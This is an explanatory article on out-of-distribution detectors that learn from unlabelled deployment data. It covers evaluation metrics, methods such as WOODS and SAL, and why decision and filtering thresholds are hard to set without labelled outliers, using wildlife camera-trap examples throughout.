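# Threshold Selection and Model Bias in Out-of-Distribution Detectors Trained on Unlabelled Data

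## What is an out-of-distribution detector trained on unlabelled data?

An out-of-distribution detector decides whether an input resembles the data a machine-learning model was trained on. It usually works alongside a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into a fixed list of classes. A classifier assigns one of its classes to every input, even inputs that belong to none of them, and the detector is meant to catch those inputs before anyone acts on the result. Du (2025), in *Foundations of Unknown-aware Machine Learning*, describes a vision model trained on road scenes that confidently labels a helicopter as a familiar road object. Some detectors are trained only on the classifier's labelled training data, but the detectors covered here are also trained on unlabelled data that a system collects while in use.

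In wildlife monitoring, for example, Muthivhi, Gustafsson and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Wildlife Out-of-Distribution Detection*, trained a classifier on camera-trap photographs of Africa's Big Five: buffalo, elephant, lion, leopard and rhino. Such a classifier could trigger a buzzer or electronic firecrackers when one of these animals approaches a village. But the same cameras also photograph animals the classifier has no class for, such as zebras and giraffes. For their tests, the researchers chose six other species that are easy to confuse with the five. The coat of a cheetah or a giraffe can look like a leopard's in some light, and a hippo has roughly the build of a rhino.

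Adding more classes makes the problem rarer but doesn't remove it. SpeciesNet, the largest of the wildlife classifiers, covers about 2,000 animals. It still cannot flag a species missing from its training data, as Huo, Muthivhi and colleagues (2025) point out in *Nearest-Class Mean and Logits Agreement for Wildlife Open-Set Recognition*.

In-distribution (ID) data are inputs from the distribution and classes that the classifier learned from, which here are photographs of the Big Five. Out-of-distribution (OOD) data, or outliers, come from outside that distribution, and in this literature they mostly belong to classes that the classifier lacks. The term has a second use that can mislead. *From Hosted Service to Field-Owned Infrastructure* (2026) reports a species accuracy of 0.901 on "out-of-distribution" photographs from desert, savanna and woodland, where the aim is to name animals correctly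 despite new surroundings. *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023), a benchmark for detectors, calls a change of class a semantic shift and a change of appearance a covariate shift. Standard OOD detection concerns only semantic shift, so a good detector accepts an infrared night photograph of a rhino even if it looks very different from the daylight pictures of rhinos in the ID data.

### Scores, thresholds and errors

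Most detectors reduce each input to one number, the score, and compare it with a threshold. The simplest score is the largest probability the classifier assigns to any class. The classifier's last layer produces a number for each class, and a function called softmax turns these numbers into probabilities that add up to 1. If the largest is 0.86, for "leopard", the score is 0.86. A high score marks a familiar input, although some methods use the reverse scale. The weakness of this score is that classifiers are often overconfident and give high probabilities to animals of unknown species too.

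The cut-off that the detector applies in use is the decision threshold, usually written λ. It accepts inputs that score above λ as ID and rejects the rest. Two errors are possible. The miss rate is the share of outliers that the detector accepts, and the false alarm rate is the share of ID inputs that it rejects. With g(x) for the score of input x, P_in for the distribution of ID inputs and P_out for the distribution of outliers:

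- miss rate = probability that g(x) > λ, for x drawn from P_out
- false alarm rate = probability that g(x) ≤ λ, for x drawn from P_in

Ten invented scores show how the two errors trade off.

| Photograph | Status | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Elephant | ID | 0.98 |
| Buffalo | ID | 0.95 |
| Lion | ID | 0.91 |
| Leopard | ID | 0.86 |
| Cheetah | OOD | 0.81 |
| Rhino at noon | ID | 0.74 |
| Wildebeest | OOD | 0.60 |
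| Rhino at dusk | ID | 0.52 |
| Giraffe | OOD | 0.41 |
| Zebra | OOD | 0.28 |

At λ = 0.70, the detector accepts the cheetah, one of the four outliers, for a miss rate of 25%. It rejects the rhino at dusk, one of the six ID photographs, for a false alarm rate of 17%. Raising λ to 0.85 makes the detector reject the cheetah, which brings the miss rate to zero, but it now also rejects both rhinos, and the false alarm rate doubles to 33%. No threshold classifies all ten correctly, because the cheetah scores higher than the rhinos.

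### FPR95 and AUROC

To compare detectors, researchers need a figure that does not depend on where each team put λ. One such figure is FPR95, the miss rate when λ is set so that the detector accepts 95% of ID test inputs. The table has only six ID photographs, and accepting five would give 83%, so the detector has to accept all six to reach 95%. That puts λ just below 0.52. The cheetah and the wildebeest both score higher, so the detector misses two of the four OOD photographs, and FPR95 is 50%.

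AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures performance across all thresholds. The curve plots the share of ID inputs accepted against the share of outliers accepted as λ varies across its whole range. The area under it equals the probability that a random ID input scores higher than a random outlier. The table holds 6 × 4 = 24 such pairs. Four ID photographs outscore the cheetah, five outscore the wildebeest, and all six outscore the giraffe and the zebra. That makes 4 + 5 + 6 + 6 = 21 correctly ordered pairs, and an AUROC of 21/24, or 0.875. A perfect ranking gives 1 and a random one gives 0.5.

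On the real photographs, Muthivhi and colleagues found that the largest softmax probability had an AUROC of 0.744 when the classifier used features from ImageNet, a large general collection of pictures. With features from SpeciesNet, the AUROC was 0.523, barely above the 0.5 expected by chance. Detectors with similar AUROCs can also have different FPR95s, because a ranking that is good overall can still be poor near the threshold. In the African half of the experiments by Huo and colleagues, the plain softmax score and a method called NNGuide had AUROCs of 93.13% and 92.85%, but their FPR95s were 19.22% and 28.67%.

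In the literature on wild data, the false positive rate (FPR) in FPR95 is the share of outliers that the detector accepts as ID, because ID is the positive class. Most readers would expect a false positive from an outlier detector to be a false alarm. *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) spells out the convention that ID is positive, but it is not universal. *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich, 2018) treats outliers as positive, so its FPR95 is the false alarm rate when the detector catches 95% of outliers. On the toy scores, λ would then have to sit just above the cheetah's 0.81, the detector would reject both rhinos, and FPR95 would be 33% instead of 50%. AUROC is 0.875 under either convention.

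Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023), in *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*, found both conventions in widely used work, along with papers that never state which they follow. *Robust Uncertainty Estimation for Classification of Maritime Objects* (2023) adds that papers cite others that use the opposite convention without explaining the switch. This matters here because later papers use the method of Hendrycks and colleagues as a baseline. Hendrycks and colleagues report an FPR95 of 38.5% for it on CIFAR-100, a standard set of small photographs in 100 classes, while a later paper on wild data reports 18.89%. The two figures measure different errors and come from detectors trained on different data. From here on, FPR95 means a miss rate.

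### Why train on wild data?

A detector could learn the boundary between familiar and unfamiliar inputs directly if it were trained on a good set of labelled outliers. Such sets are scarce because no one can sample "everything else". For the Big Five classifier, that includes hundreds of other species, as well as goats, people, vehicles and branches moving in the wind. Muthivhi and colleagues say that outlier training data is hard to obtain in wildlife work, and they trained on ID photographs alone. But they set aside 9,000 outlier photographs to tune the thresholds of some methods, which a team setting up a camera at a new site could not do.

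One way round the shortage is to use stand-ins. Hendrycks and colleagues trained classifiers to spread their probabilities evenly over all classes when shown pictures from large public collections, such as 80 Million Tiny Images. Katz-Samuels, Nakhleh and colleagues (2022) object in *Training OOD Detectors in their Natural Habitats* that stand-ins collected in advance may look nothing like the outliers that turn up in use, and that someone has to remove any ID examples from the collection.

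Their alternative is wild data, the unlabelled inputs that arrive once a classifier is in use. A camera at a waterhole collects these in its normal operation. They cost almost nothing and need no annotation, and the outliers among them are the ones the classifier actually faces, such as this reserve's giraffes and passing trucks. The drawback is that the photographs come mixed, with no labels to separate the giraffes from the elephants. *Medix* (2025) is one of several later methods that also start with mixed, unlabelled data.

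Katz-Samuels and colleagues describe the mixture with a formula from robust statistics, the Huber contamination model:

P_wild = (1 − π)P_in + πP_out

P_wild is the distribution of the wild data, P_in is the distribution of ID inputs without their labels, and P_out is the distribution of the outliers. The outlier share π is the fraction of wild data that is OOD. It is greater than 0 and at most 1; the researchers exclude π = 0 because nothing new would then occur. Each wild photograph comes from P_out with probability π and otherwise from P_in. If π is 0.1, a batch of 10,000 photographs holds about 1,000 outliers and 9,000 members of the Big Five. The learning algorithm receives the photographs without any record of which distribution each came from, and in a real deployment nobody knows π either.

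In experiments, researchers choose π themselves. They typically split the 50,000 training photographs of CIFAR-100 in half, keep one half as labelled ID data, and mix the other with pictures from a different dataset. Katz-Samuels and colleagues varied π from 0.05 to 1. Researchers often default to 0.1, reasoning that most inputs in practice remain familiar.

The formula assumes that the same distribution, P_in, describes both the labelled training data and the ID part of the wild data. This assumption fails if, for example, all the labelled photographs of elephants were taken in daylight and most of the wild ones were taken at night. The night-time elephants are ID by class, but an algorithm that compares them with the labelled photographs may treat them as outliers.

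The outliers in the wild data, which come from P_out, may differ from those in the data the detector is later used on. Katz-Samuels and colleagues therefore distinguish two settings. In the stationary setting, the test outliers come from the same source as those in the wild data, as when a team trains the detector on photographs from one waterhole, including giraffes and zebras, and keeps using it there. In the non-stationary setting, they come from a different source, as when the team moves the detector to a reserve with other animals. To benchmark the stationary setting, the researchers mix photographs of house numbers into the wild data and test on house numbers. For the non-stationary setting, they mix in random pictures from the web and test on house numbers, textures or scenes. The argument for treating wild data as a sample of the model's inputs in use is strongest in the stationary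 setting.

### Two thresholds

Many of these methods first filter the wild data for inputs that look like outliers, then train a detector to separate those inputs from the labelled ID data. The filter has its own cut-off in addition to the detector's, and papers often call both the "threshold".

The filtering threshold determines the candidate outliers, which are the wild inputs that the training step will treat as outliers. Some of them will be ID inputs that the filter marked wrongly. The decision threshold comes later and determines whether the finished detector accepts or rejects an input. *How Does Unlabeled Data Provably Help Out-of-Distribution Detection?* (Du, Fang and colleagues, 2024) uses T for the filtering threshold and λ for the decision threshold, and applies them to different scores. The filtering score comes from the classifier trained on ID data and is high for unfamiliar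 inputs, while the final detector produces a new score that is high for familiar ones.

| | Filtering threshold (T) | Decision threshold (λ) |
|---|---|---|
| When it applies | Before the detector's training | In use, and in tests |
| What it sorts | Wild data already collected | Each new input |
| If it lets an outlier through | The detector loses a training example | The system acts on a wrong label |
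| If it catches an ID input | The detector trains on a wrong label | The system ignores a real elephant |

Both thresholds can be set from ID data alone, and often are. Du and colleagues suggest setting T so that, for example, 95% of labelled ID inputs fall below it, and FPR95 fixes λ by a similar rule. But T also affects what the detector learns. In the batch of 10,000 wild photographs with π = 0.1, a filter that wrongly marks 5% of ID inputs puts about 450 photographs of the Big Five among the candidate outliers, and the detector then trains on them as examples of what to reject. Correcting a poor T therefore means filtering and training again, whereas a poor λ can be changed without retraining. Every detector that has to accept or reject an input needs a decision threshold, but not every method has a filtering threshold. WOODS, proposed by Katz-Samuels and colleagues, trains on all the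 wild data at once.

Geng, Li and colleagues (2025) argue in *LoD* that detectors that learn from wild data have two weaknesses. The first, the "threshold selection dilemma", is that a threshold for picking outliers out of the wild data is hard to choose without a pure sample of outliers. The second, the "model-bias issue", is that labelled ID data dominate the training, especially in the two-step methods, so the model tends to fit outliers as if they were ID.

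## How do these detectors learn, and where do they set thresholds?

Detectors that learn from wild data build on two older methods, outlier exposure and energy regularisation. Both train a classifier with extra images and treat all of those images as outliers.

In outlier exposure, Hendrycks and colleagues fine-tune a trained classifier with two losses. On labelled ID photographs, the loss is −log p, where p is the probability that the classifier gives the correct class. On the extra pictures, the loss is the cross-entropy between the classifier's output and a uniform distribution, which is lowest when the Big Five classifier gives each animal a probability of 0.2. In the image experiments, the second loss has half the weight of the first. The score is still the largest softmax probability, but an outlier should now score close to 0.2.

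Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, replace the softmax score with a quantity called energy. It comes from the logits, the raw numbers that the classifier's last layer produces for each class. With f_k(x) for the logit of class k:

E(x) = −log Σ exp(f_k(x)), summed over all classes k

Larger logits give lower energy, and familiar inputs tend to have low energy. Softmax loses information about the overall size of the logits because it depends only on the differences between them. In one example from the paper, a classifier is trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. It gives a CIFAR-10 photograph a softmax score of 1.0 and a picture of a house number 0.99. Their energies, −11.19 and −7.11, are much easier to tell apart.

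Energy regularisation widens that gap with two margins. It penalises an ID image by (E − m_in)² only if the image's energy E is above m_in, and an extra image by (m_out − E)² only if its energy is below m_out. After training, Liu and colleagues use ID data to choose a threshold at which the detector accepts a high fraction of ID inputs.

Both methods need extra pictures that contain no ID inputs, so both teams removed the CIFAR images from their web collection before training. Doing the same with wild data would require labelling it. In a batch of 10,000 wild photographs with π = 0.1, 9,000 show the Big Five. Outlier exposure trains the classifier to be unsure about these 9,000, even though the labelled photographs train it to be sure about the same animals.

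Suppose an idealised classifier has unlimited data but cannot tell a labelled elephant from an unlabelled one. The labelled photographs pull the elephant probability towards 1 with weight 1, and the unlabelled ones pull it towards 0.2 with weight 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45. The best compromise is (1 + 0.45 × 0.2) / 1.45, or about 0.75. Outliers still end up at 0.2, so elephants would still rank above them, but by a smaller margin. With real networks and limited data, the damage is considerable. When Katz-Samuels and colleagues lowered π from 1 to 0.05 on CIFAR-100, the FPR95 of outlier exposure rose from 44% to 75%.

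### WOODS: accept as few wild inputs as possible

Katz-Samuels and colleagues address this problem with WOODS. If they had a clean sample of outliers, they would train the detector to minimise the share of outliers it accepts, subject to two limits: it may reject at most a share α of ID inputs, and the classifier must stay nearly as accurate as before. Since they have no clean sample, they instead minimise the share of wild inputs that the detector accepts, and keep both limits.

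This works even though most wild inputs are ID and the detector should accept them. To see why, let R_out be a detector's miss rate, R_in its false alarm rate and R_wild the share of wild inputs it accepts.

A fraction π of the wild inputs are outliers, and the detector accepts R_out of those. The remaining 1 − π are ID, and it accepts 1 − R_in of those. Adding the two groups gives

R_wild = πR_out + (1 − π)(1 − R_in)

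If R_in stays at α, the second term is constant, so R_wild can fall only if R_out, the miss rate that nobody can measure directly, falls. Three hypothetical detectors, run on the batch of 10,000 photographs with π = 0.1, illustrate this.

| Detector | Miss rate | False alarm rate | Outliers accepted | ID inputs accepted | Wild inputs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 5% | 300 | 8,550 | 8,850 |
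| B | 10% | 5% | 100 | 8,550 | 8,650 |
| C | 30% | 10% | 300 | 8,100 | 8,400 |

A and B have the same false alarm rate, so the 200 extra photographs that A accepts must all be outliers. A team could learn that B is better without labelling any wild photographs or knowing π. Detector C accepts the fewest wild inputs but is worse than both, because it does so by rejecting more of the Big Five. A false alarm limit of α = 0.05 rules C out, and the team can check whether a detector meets it using labelled ID data. Without a limit, the best solution would be to reject everything.

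Katz-Samuels and colleagues assume that one of the best permitted detectors has a false alarm rate of exactly α, the limit. The argument needs this assumption because the objective favours detectors that use their whole false alarm allowance, even if another detector misses fewer outliers and raises fewer false alarms. At π = 0.1, rejecting one more percent of the ID inputs lowers R_wild by 0.9 percentage points, while rejecting one more percent of the outliers lowers it by only 0.1. The assumption is mild for detectors with a continuous score, since a stricter cut-off uses up the rest of the allowance and never raises the miss rate.

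The formula also relies on the labelled and wild ID inputs having the same distribution. If only daylight images of elephants are labelled, rejecting the night-time ones lowers R_wild without breaking any limit, so training would favour rejecting them.

### Training with a cut at zero

Gradient-based training cannot work with counts of accepted inputs, because a small change in the network's weights usually leaves a count unchanged. WOODS replaces the 0 or 1 that each input adds to a count with the sigmoid function, σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)), which rises smoothly from 0 to 1. Since σ(t) + σ(−t) = 1, the smoothed values for "accept" and "reject" still add up to 1 for every input, so the formula for R_wild also holds for the smoothed rates.

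WOODS scores each input by its energy and sets the threshold at zero. It trains the network to give ID inputs negative energy and outliers positive energy. An ordinary classifier isn't trained to separate them this way. In the example from Liu and colleagues, the photograph and the house number both have energies well below zero, so a threshold of zero would accept the house number as ID along with the photograph.

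Training can fix this because adding the same constant to every logit lowers the energy by that constant without changing the class probabilities. If all five logits for a giraffe are −2, the sum of their exponentials is about 0.68 and the energy is +0.39, so the detector rejects it. If they are all +2, the energy is −3.61 and the detector accepts it, although the class probabilities are 0.2 in both cases. WOODS sets the threshold in advance and trains the model to move the inputs' energies to either side of it.

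Katz-Samuels and colleagues set α, the limit on the smoothed false alarm rate on training data, to 0.05. The actual false alarm rate with a cut at zero can differ. Each rejected ID input adds at least 0.5 to the smoothed total, so a smoothed average of 0.05 allows a false alarm rate of up to 10%. The algorithm also has a tolerance of 0.05 and does not strengthen its penalty until the average passes 0.10, where up to 20% would be possible. These are worst cases, but they mean that a cut at zero does not guarantee a rate of 5% or less. The limit on the classifier is also loose, allowing its loss to rise to twice that of the pre-trained model.

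To enforce both limits, WOODS uses the augmented Lagrangian method, a standard technique that turns limits into adjustable penalties. Each limit has a price per unit of violation and a second penalty that grows with the square of the violation. The training repeats these steps:

1. Draw 128 wild and 128 labelled inputs, and adjust the network to lower the smoothed R_wild plus the penalties.
2. After each pass through the data, check both limits on the labelled ID data.
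3. Raise the price of a limit that the network exceeds, and lower it if the network has room to spare.
4. If the violation is larger than the tolerance, multiply the squared penalty by a factor such as 1.1 or 1.5.

Here the balance between the losses changes during training, depending on how many ID inputs the detector is rejecting. In outlier exposure, a researcher chooses a fixed weight for the second loss.

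Katz-Samuels and colleagues also tried replacing the energy with the output of a small extra network. They expected this variant to do worse when the outliers encountered in use differ from those in the wild data. Energy partly separates familiar from unfamiliar inputs before any training on outliers, while a new network starts from random guesses.

### What the wild data can and cannot tell WOODS

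The share of outliers limits how much WOODS can learn. Rearranging the formula gives

R_out = (R_wild − (1 − π)(1 − R_in)) / π

Any error in measuring R_wild is divided by π. If a sample puts R_wild off by one percentage point, the implied miss rate is off by 10 points at π = 0.1 and by 20 at π = 0.05. The same 1/π appears in the error bound that Katz-Samuels and colleagues prove for the case of two classes. With high probability, the smoothed miss rate of the trained detector is at most

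best achievable rate + c(ε_n + ε_m)/π

The constant is c, and ε_n and ε_m are sampling errors that depend on the number of labelled inputs, n, and wild inputs, m. If these errors shrink in proportion to one over the square root of the sample size, halving π requires four times as much of both kinds of data to keep the same guarantee. The false alarm bound doesn't depend on π in this way, because labelled ID data are enough to measure false alarms.

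For deep networks, the bound is more useful as a guide than for its numerical value, because the sampling errors include a term for how well a network can fit random labels, and large networks can fit them almost perfectly. Katz-Samuels and colleagues acknowledge this. They argue that penalising large weights, training both tasks together and starting from a pre-trained classifier all constrain the network, but part of their argument is a conjecture.

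The formula can also help a team choose between trained detectors. The team can set aside some labelled ID inputs and some wild inputs, then choose the detector and cut-off that accept the fewest wild inputs while rejecting at most 5% of the ID inputs. Katz-Samuels and colleagues prove a similar bound for this procedure, although they tuned the method with known outliers in their experiments. For any single detector, the rule always picks the strictest cut-off that the 5% limit allows, so the threshold depends only on the ID data, and the wild data only help to choose between detectors.

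### SAL: filter first, then train

WOODS never decides which wild photographs are outliers. SAL, short for Separate And Learn, does. It is the two-step method of Du and colleagues.

The filter works with gradients. The gradient for an input is a list with one number per weight in the network, which gives the rate at which the loss changes as that weight changes. If the classifier already handles a photograph well, the gradient is small. A photograph that fits none of its classes tends to have a larger one. The filter has six steps:

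1. Train the classifier on the labelled ID data, then average its gradients over those data.
2. Run the classifier on each wild input, treat the predicted class as the true label, and compute the gradient.
3. Subtract the average ID gradient from each result.
4. Stack the results in a matrix and find its top singular vector, v. This is the direction, of length 1, along which the squared projections of all the wild gradients have the largest sum.
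5. Project each wild gradient on v and square the result. This is the filtering score, τ.
6. Mark every wild input with τ above T as a candidate outlier, where T is the value below which 95% of the labelled ID inputs fall.

An invented example with a two-weight network shows the steps from the fourth onwards. The table lists six wild photographs and their gradients after the subtraction.

| Photograph | Status | Gradient minus ID average | Score τ |
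|---|---|---|---|
| Giraffe | OOD | (2.4, 1.8) | 9.00 |
| Zebra | OOD | (1.6, 1.2) | 4.00 |
| Rhino at dusk | ID | (−0.8, −0.6) | 1.00 |
| Cheetah | OOD | (0.48, 0.36) | 0.36 |
| Elephant | ID | (0.4, 0.3) | 0.25 |
| Buffalo | ID | (−0.3, 0.4) | 0.00 |

The top singular vector v is (0.8, 0.6). The giraffe's projection is 2.4 × 0.8 + 1.8 × 0.6 = 3, so its score is 3² = 9. The giraffe and the zebra largely determine the direction of v because their gradients are much longer than the others. Squaring removes the sign, so the rhino at dusk gets a fairly high score even though its gradient points the opposite way.

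Suppose we set T to 0.8 because 95% of the labelled photographs score below that value. The filter then marks the giraffe, the zebra and the rhino as candidates but misses the cheetah. Raising T to 2 would also exclude the rhino. The filter would include the cheetah only if T were below 0.36.

The cheetah scores low because the filter relies on predicted labels. If the classifier is almost certain that the cheetah is a leopard, treating "leopard" as the true label gives almost no loss and a small gradient. The filter is therefore weakest on outliers about which the classifier is overconfident. Using random labels instead made detection worse when Du and colleagues tried it on CIFAR-100, raising the average FPR95 from 1.88% to 57.39%.

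Their experiments differ from the six steps by computing gradients only for the penultimate layer's weights and by keeping a separate average gradient and singular vector for each predicted class.

After filtering, they train a new binary detector on the labelled ID data and the candidate outliers. Its output should be positive for ID inputs and negative for candidates, with the cut-off again at zero. The training loss averages over the two groups separately, so a small set of candidates counts as much as a large set of ID photographs. Training also includes the classifier's own loss, to keep the classifier accurate. They discard wild inputs that score below T.

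When Du and colleagues skipped this second stage and used the filtering score itself as the detector on CIFAR-100, the average FPR95 was 33.58%, compared with 1.88% for the full method.

### What SAL's Theorem 1 bounds

The filter makes two kinds of error on the wild data. ERR_in is the share of ID inputs that it wrongly marks as outliers, and ERR_out is the share of outliers that it overlooks. Theorem 1 gives an upper bound on each, and both hold together with a probability of at least 0.9. With constants and sampling errors grouped together, they are

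- ERR_in ≤ (8β₁R* + e₁) / T
- ERR_out ≤ (max(0, 1 − Δ/π) + e₂) / (1 − T/M)

R* is the lowest average loss a classifier of this type can reach on ID data, and β₁ limits how quickly gradients change with the weights. M is the highest possible score. The sampling errors e₁ and e₂ shrink with more data. Apart from sampling error, Δ/π is a lower bound on the average score of the wild outliers.

Raising T lowers the first bound and raises the second. The first bound follows from Markov's inequality, which limits how many values can be far above a low average. Suppose the wild ID inputs have an average score of at most 0.02. If more than 5% of them scored above 0.4, those inputs alone would bring the average above 0.02. So the filter wrongly marks at most 5% of them at T = 0.4, and at most 2.5% at T = 0.8.

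The second bound applies the same argument in reverse to limit the share of outliers that score at or below the threshold T. If scores run from 0 to 1 and the outliers average 0.6, at most (1 − 0.6)/(1 − T) of them can score T or less. That is 50% at T = 0.2 and 67% at T = 0.4.

The published proof of this second bound appears to omit a factor of M. It divides the outliers' scores by M to scale them to between 0 and 1, but does not divide their average by M. As stated, the main term becomes zero once the average outlier score reaches 1, whatever the maximum is. But if half the outliers score 0 and the other half score 2, the average is 1 and any positive T still misses half of them. With the factor restored, Δ/π becomes Δ/(πM), and the main term is zero only if the outliers' average equals the maximum. Theorem 2 in the same paper, which gives conditions for the main term to be zero, has the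 same problem. Changing T still moves the two bounds in opposite directions, but the error rates that Du and colleagues measured are better evidence of how well the filter works.

The theorem also makes several assumptions:

- The loss is smooth, and the network's weights stay within a bounded region.
- The predicted label gives a loss no higher than any other label would. This holds for the usual classification loss.
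- For every classifier with a low enough loss on ID data, the average gradients of ID and wild data differ by more than some amount ζ, and ζ is large compared with the best achievable ID loss.
- The numbers of labelled and wild inputs are large compared with the number of weights.

The condition on ζ is harder to meet when outliers are rare, because the average gradient of the wild data is then closer to the ID average. The gap between them is π times the gap between pure outliers and ID data, so at π = 0.1 it is only a tenth as large. The condition on sample size is also hard to meet, because the CIFAR experiments have 25,000 labelled images and modern networks usually have far more weights than that. The theorem shows how the errors depend on T, but it doesn't give a realistic estimate of their size.

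The bounds hold for any T across most of the possible range, so they don't determine which T to use, and the 95% rule is only a convention. The value of T that balances the bounds depends on π, ζ and other quantities that a team in the field does not know.

Theorem 3 relates the finished detector's error to the filter's errors. The term for wrongly marked ID inputs includes the factor (1 − π)/π, the number of wild ID inputs per outlier. In the batch with π = 0.1, wrongly marking 5% of ID inputs put 450 Big Five photographs among the candidates, compared with 900 real outliers if the filter catches 90% of them. At π = 0.05, the same error rates would produce 475 Big Five photographs and 450 real outliers, so more than half of the candidates used as outliers in training would be ID.

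### Where each method puts its thresholds

*Medix* keeps SAL's second stage but replaces the filter. It takes the median of the wild gradients for each weight and measures the distance between this median gradient and the average ID gradient. It then removes the wild inputs whose removal reduces this distance most, and repeats. The removed inputs are the candidate outliers. It stops when further removals reduce the distance by less than a preset amount, ε, or after a maximum number of rounds.

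This avoids a cut-off on individual scores, but ε has much the same role as T, since stopping late marks more ID inputs as outliers and stopping early misses more real outliers. The accompanying theory can't be used to choose when to stop, because it covers an ideal filter that keeps exactly as many wild inputs as there are ID inputs among them, and nobody knows that number in deployment.

WOODS, SAL and *Medix* all train towards a threshold of zero, but their main results do not measure performance at that threshold, because FPR95 uses its own threshold and AUROC uses none. The table shows the methods' own thresholds.

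| Method | Filtering threshold | Decision threshold | Data used to set them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier exposure | None | None built in | None |
| Energy regularisation | None | Energy cut-off chosen after training | ID data |
| WOODS | None | Energy of 0, fixed before training | Labelled ID data limit false alarms to about 5%; wild data push outliers above 0 |
| SAL | T, on the squared gradient projection | Detector output of 0, fixed before training | Labelled ID data set T; labelled ID data and candidate outliers train the detector around 0 |
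| *Medix* | Stopping rule ε | Detector output of 0, fixed before training | ε is preset; labelled ID data and candidate outliers train the detector around 0 |

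## Why is a threshold hard to choose without labelled outliers?

Labelled ID data are enough to control false alarms. A team that holds out 1,000 labelled photographs of the Big Five from training can score them, set the cut-off to reject 50, and expect to reject about 5% of new Big Five photographs. But the team can't tell from those photographs how many giraffes the detector will accept. This gap causes the "threshold selection dilemma" that Geng and colleagues describe.

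ID data also don't determine which 5% to reject. One detector might reject the darkest photographs and another the blurriest, and the better choice depends on what the outliers look like. Without outliers, the usual approach is to reject the inputs that are rarest in the ID data. *Semi-Supervised Novelty Detection* (Blanchard, Lee and Scott, 2010) shows that this is the best policy if outliers are spread evenly over the range of ID inputs. That condition fails for cheetahs, because their photographs cluster where the leopard photographs are.

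Wild data help reveal outliers that look like inliers. A single cheetah that looks like a leopard will pass for one, but with a few hundred cheetahs, the wild data would contain more leopard-like photographs than expected from the labelled data. Blanchard and colleagues based their method on such excesses, and their work inspired WOODS. An excess can improve a detector, but it is not enough to measure the detector's miss rate.

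### One equation with two unknowns

Suppose a filter or detector flags every input on the outlier side of its threshold. Let a be the false alarm rate, d the detection rate (1 minus the miss rate), and q the share of the wild data that it flags. Then

q = (1 − π)a + πd

This is the formula behind WOODS, written for rejected inputs instead of accepted ones. A team can count q and can estimate a from labelled ID data. That leaves one equation with two unknowns, π and d.

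If a = 5% and q = 10%, the filter flags 1,000 of 10,000 wild photographs. The table shows three situations that would produce these figures.

| π | Outliers in the batch | False alarms | Outliers flagged | Outliers missed | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06 | 600 | 470 | 530 | 70 | 12% |
| 0.1 | 1,000 | 450 | 550 | 450 | 45% |
| 0.2 | 2,000 | 400 | 600 | 1,400 | 70% |

The full range is wider still, from the filter catching every outlier at π = 0.053 to missing 90% of them at π = 1. The team knows that at most 500 of the 1,000 flagged photographs can be false alarms, so at least half are real outliers. But it doesn't know how many outliers are among the other 9,000.

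Trying a second threshold doesn't help. It gives a second equation, but also a second unknown detection rate.

Knowing π would make the equation solvable, but any error in q would still be divided by π, as in WOODS. At π = 0.01, an error of 0.3 percentage points, which is typical for a sample of 10,000, puts d off by 30 points. Errors in a grow almost as much. If the true false alarm rate on the wild photographs is 6% instead of 5%, because some of the elephants were photographed at night, the estimated detection rate is 9 points too high at π = 0.1 and 99 points too high at π = 0.01.

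The main theorem of Blanchard and colleagues contains the same division by π. Suppose the share of wild data a detector accepts is L higher than the share the best permitted detector accepts, and its false alarm rate is ε above the limit. Its miss rate is then at most (L + (1 − π)ε)/π above the best achievable miss rate.

### When can wild data reveal π?

More data reduces the sampling error but may not reveal π. Blanchard and colleagues point out that even someone who knew the ID and wild distributions exactly could not work out π without a further assumption.

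A batch of 9,000 Big Five photographs and 1,000 photographs of giraffes and zebras could contain the same images as a batch of 8,000 Big Five photographs and 2,000 outliers. This would happen if 1,000 of the outliers were giraffes and zebras, and the rest were unknown animals whose photographs followed exactly the same distribution as those of the Big Five. No statistic computed from the images could distinguish the two cases. It is far-fetched that unknown animals would look identical to all five species, but a cheetah in bad light can look almost like a leopard.

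Blanchard and colleagues rule out such doubles by further assuming that no part of the outlier distribution is a copy of P_in. *Semi-Supervised Novelty Detection* calls an outlier distribution that meets this condition a "proper novelty distribution", while *Classification with Asymmetric Label Noise* (2013) and later papers call the condition irreducibility. If p_in and p_out are the densities of ID inputs and outliers, the ratio p_out(x)/p_in(x) must reach zero, or come arbitrarily close to it, somewhere. This means that some kind of ID photograph must practically never occur among the outliers.

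If outliers never produce a particular kind of photograph, its frequency in the wild data is exactly 1 − π times its frequency in the ID data, so π can be calculated from the two frequencies. More generally, *Mixture Proportion Estimation Beyond Irreducibility* (2023) gives the largest ID share that fits the data as the lowest value of p_wild(x)/p_in(x). An invented example sorts photographs into three kinds, with a true π of 0.1 in both cases.

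| Kind of photograph | Labelled ID | Outliers, case A | Wild, case A | Wild ÷ ID, case A | Outliers, case B | Wild, case B | Wild ÷ ID, case B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bulky grey animal | 80% | 0% | 72% | 0.90 | 40% | 76% | 0.95 |
| Spotted cat | 20% | 30% | 21% | 1.05 | 30% | 21% | 1.05 |
| Long neck | 0% | 70% | 7% | – | 30% | 3% | – |

In case A, the lowest ratio is 0.90, which gives the correct π of 0.1. In case B, many outliers are hippos, which look like rhinos here. The lowest ratio is 0.95, so the team would conclude that π is 0.05, half the true value.

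An estimate of π that is too low makes a filter look better than it is. In case B, a filter that flags only long necks catches 30% of the outliers. It flags 3% of the wild data and no ID inputs, so a team that believed π was 0.05 would calculate a detection rate of 60%.

Sources differ on how often irreducibility holds. *Rethinking Class-Prior Estimation for Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (2020) argues that it fails in many applications, because it cannot hold if there are finitely many kinds of input and each can come from either class. But *Class Proportion Estimation with Application to Multiclass Anomaly Rejection* (2013) gives an example where it holds even though the classes overlap completely. In that example, ID inputs and outliers follow normal distributions with different means, and the ID distribution is at least as wide, so the ratio of outlier density to ID density goes to zero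 on the side away from the outliers.

Outliers are often more varied than ID data, though, so their scores are the more widely spread. If ID scores have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and outlier scores have mean 3 and standard deviation 2, the ratio never falls below about 0.11. Even with perfect data, the estimate of π would then be 0.089 instead of 0.1. That error is small, but a team without labelled outliers can't check whether its own error is small too.

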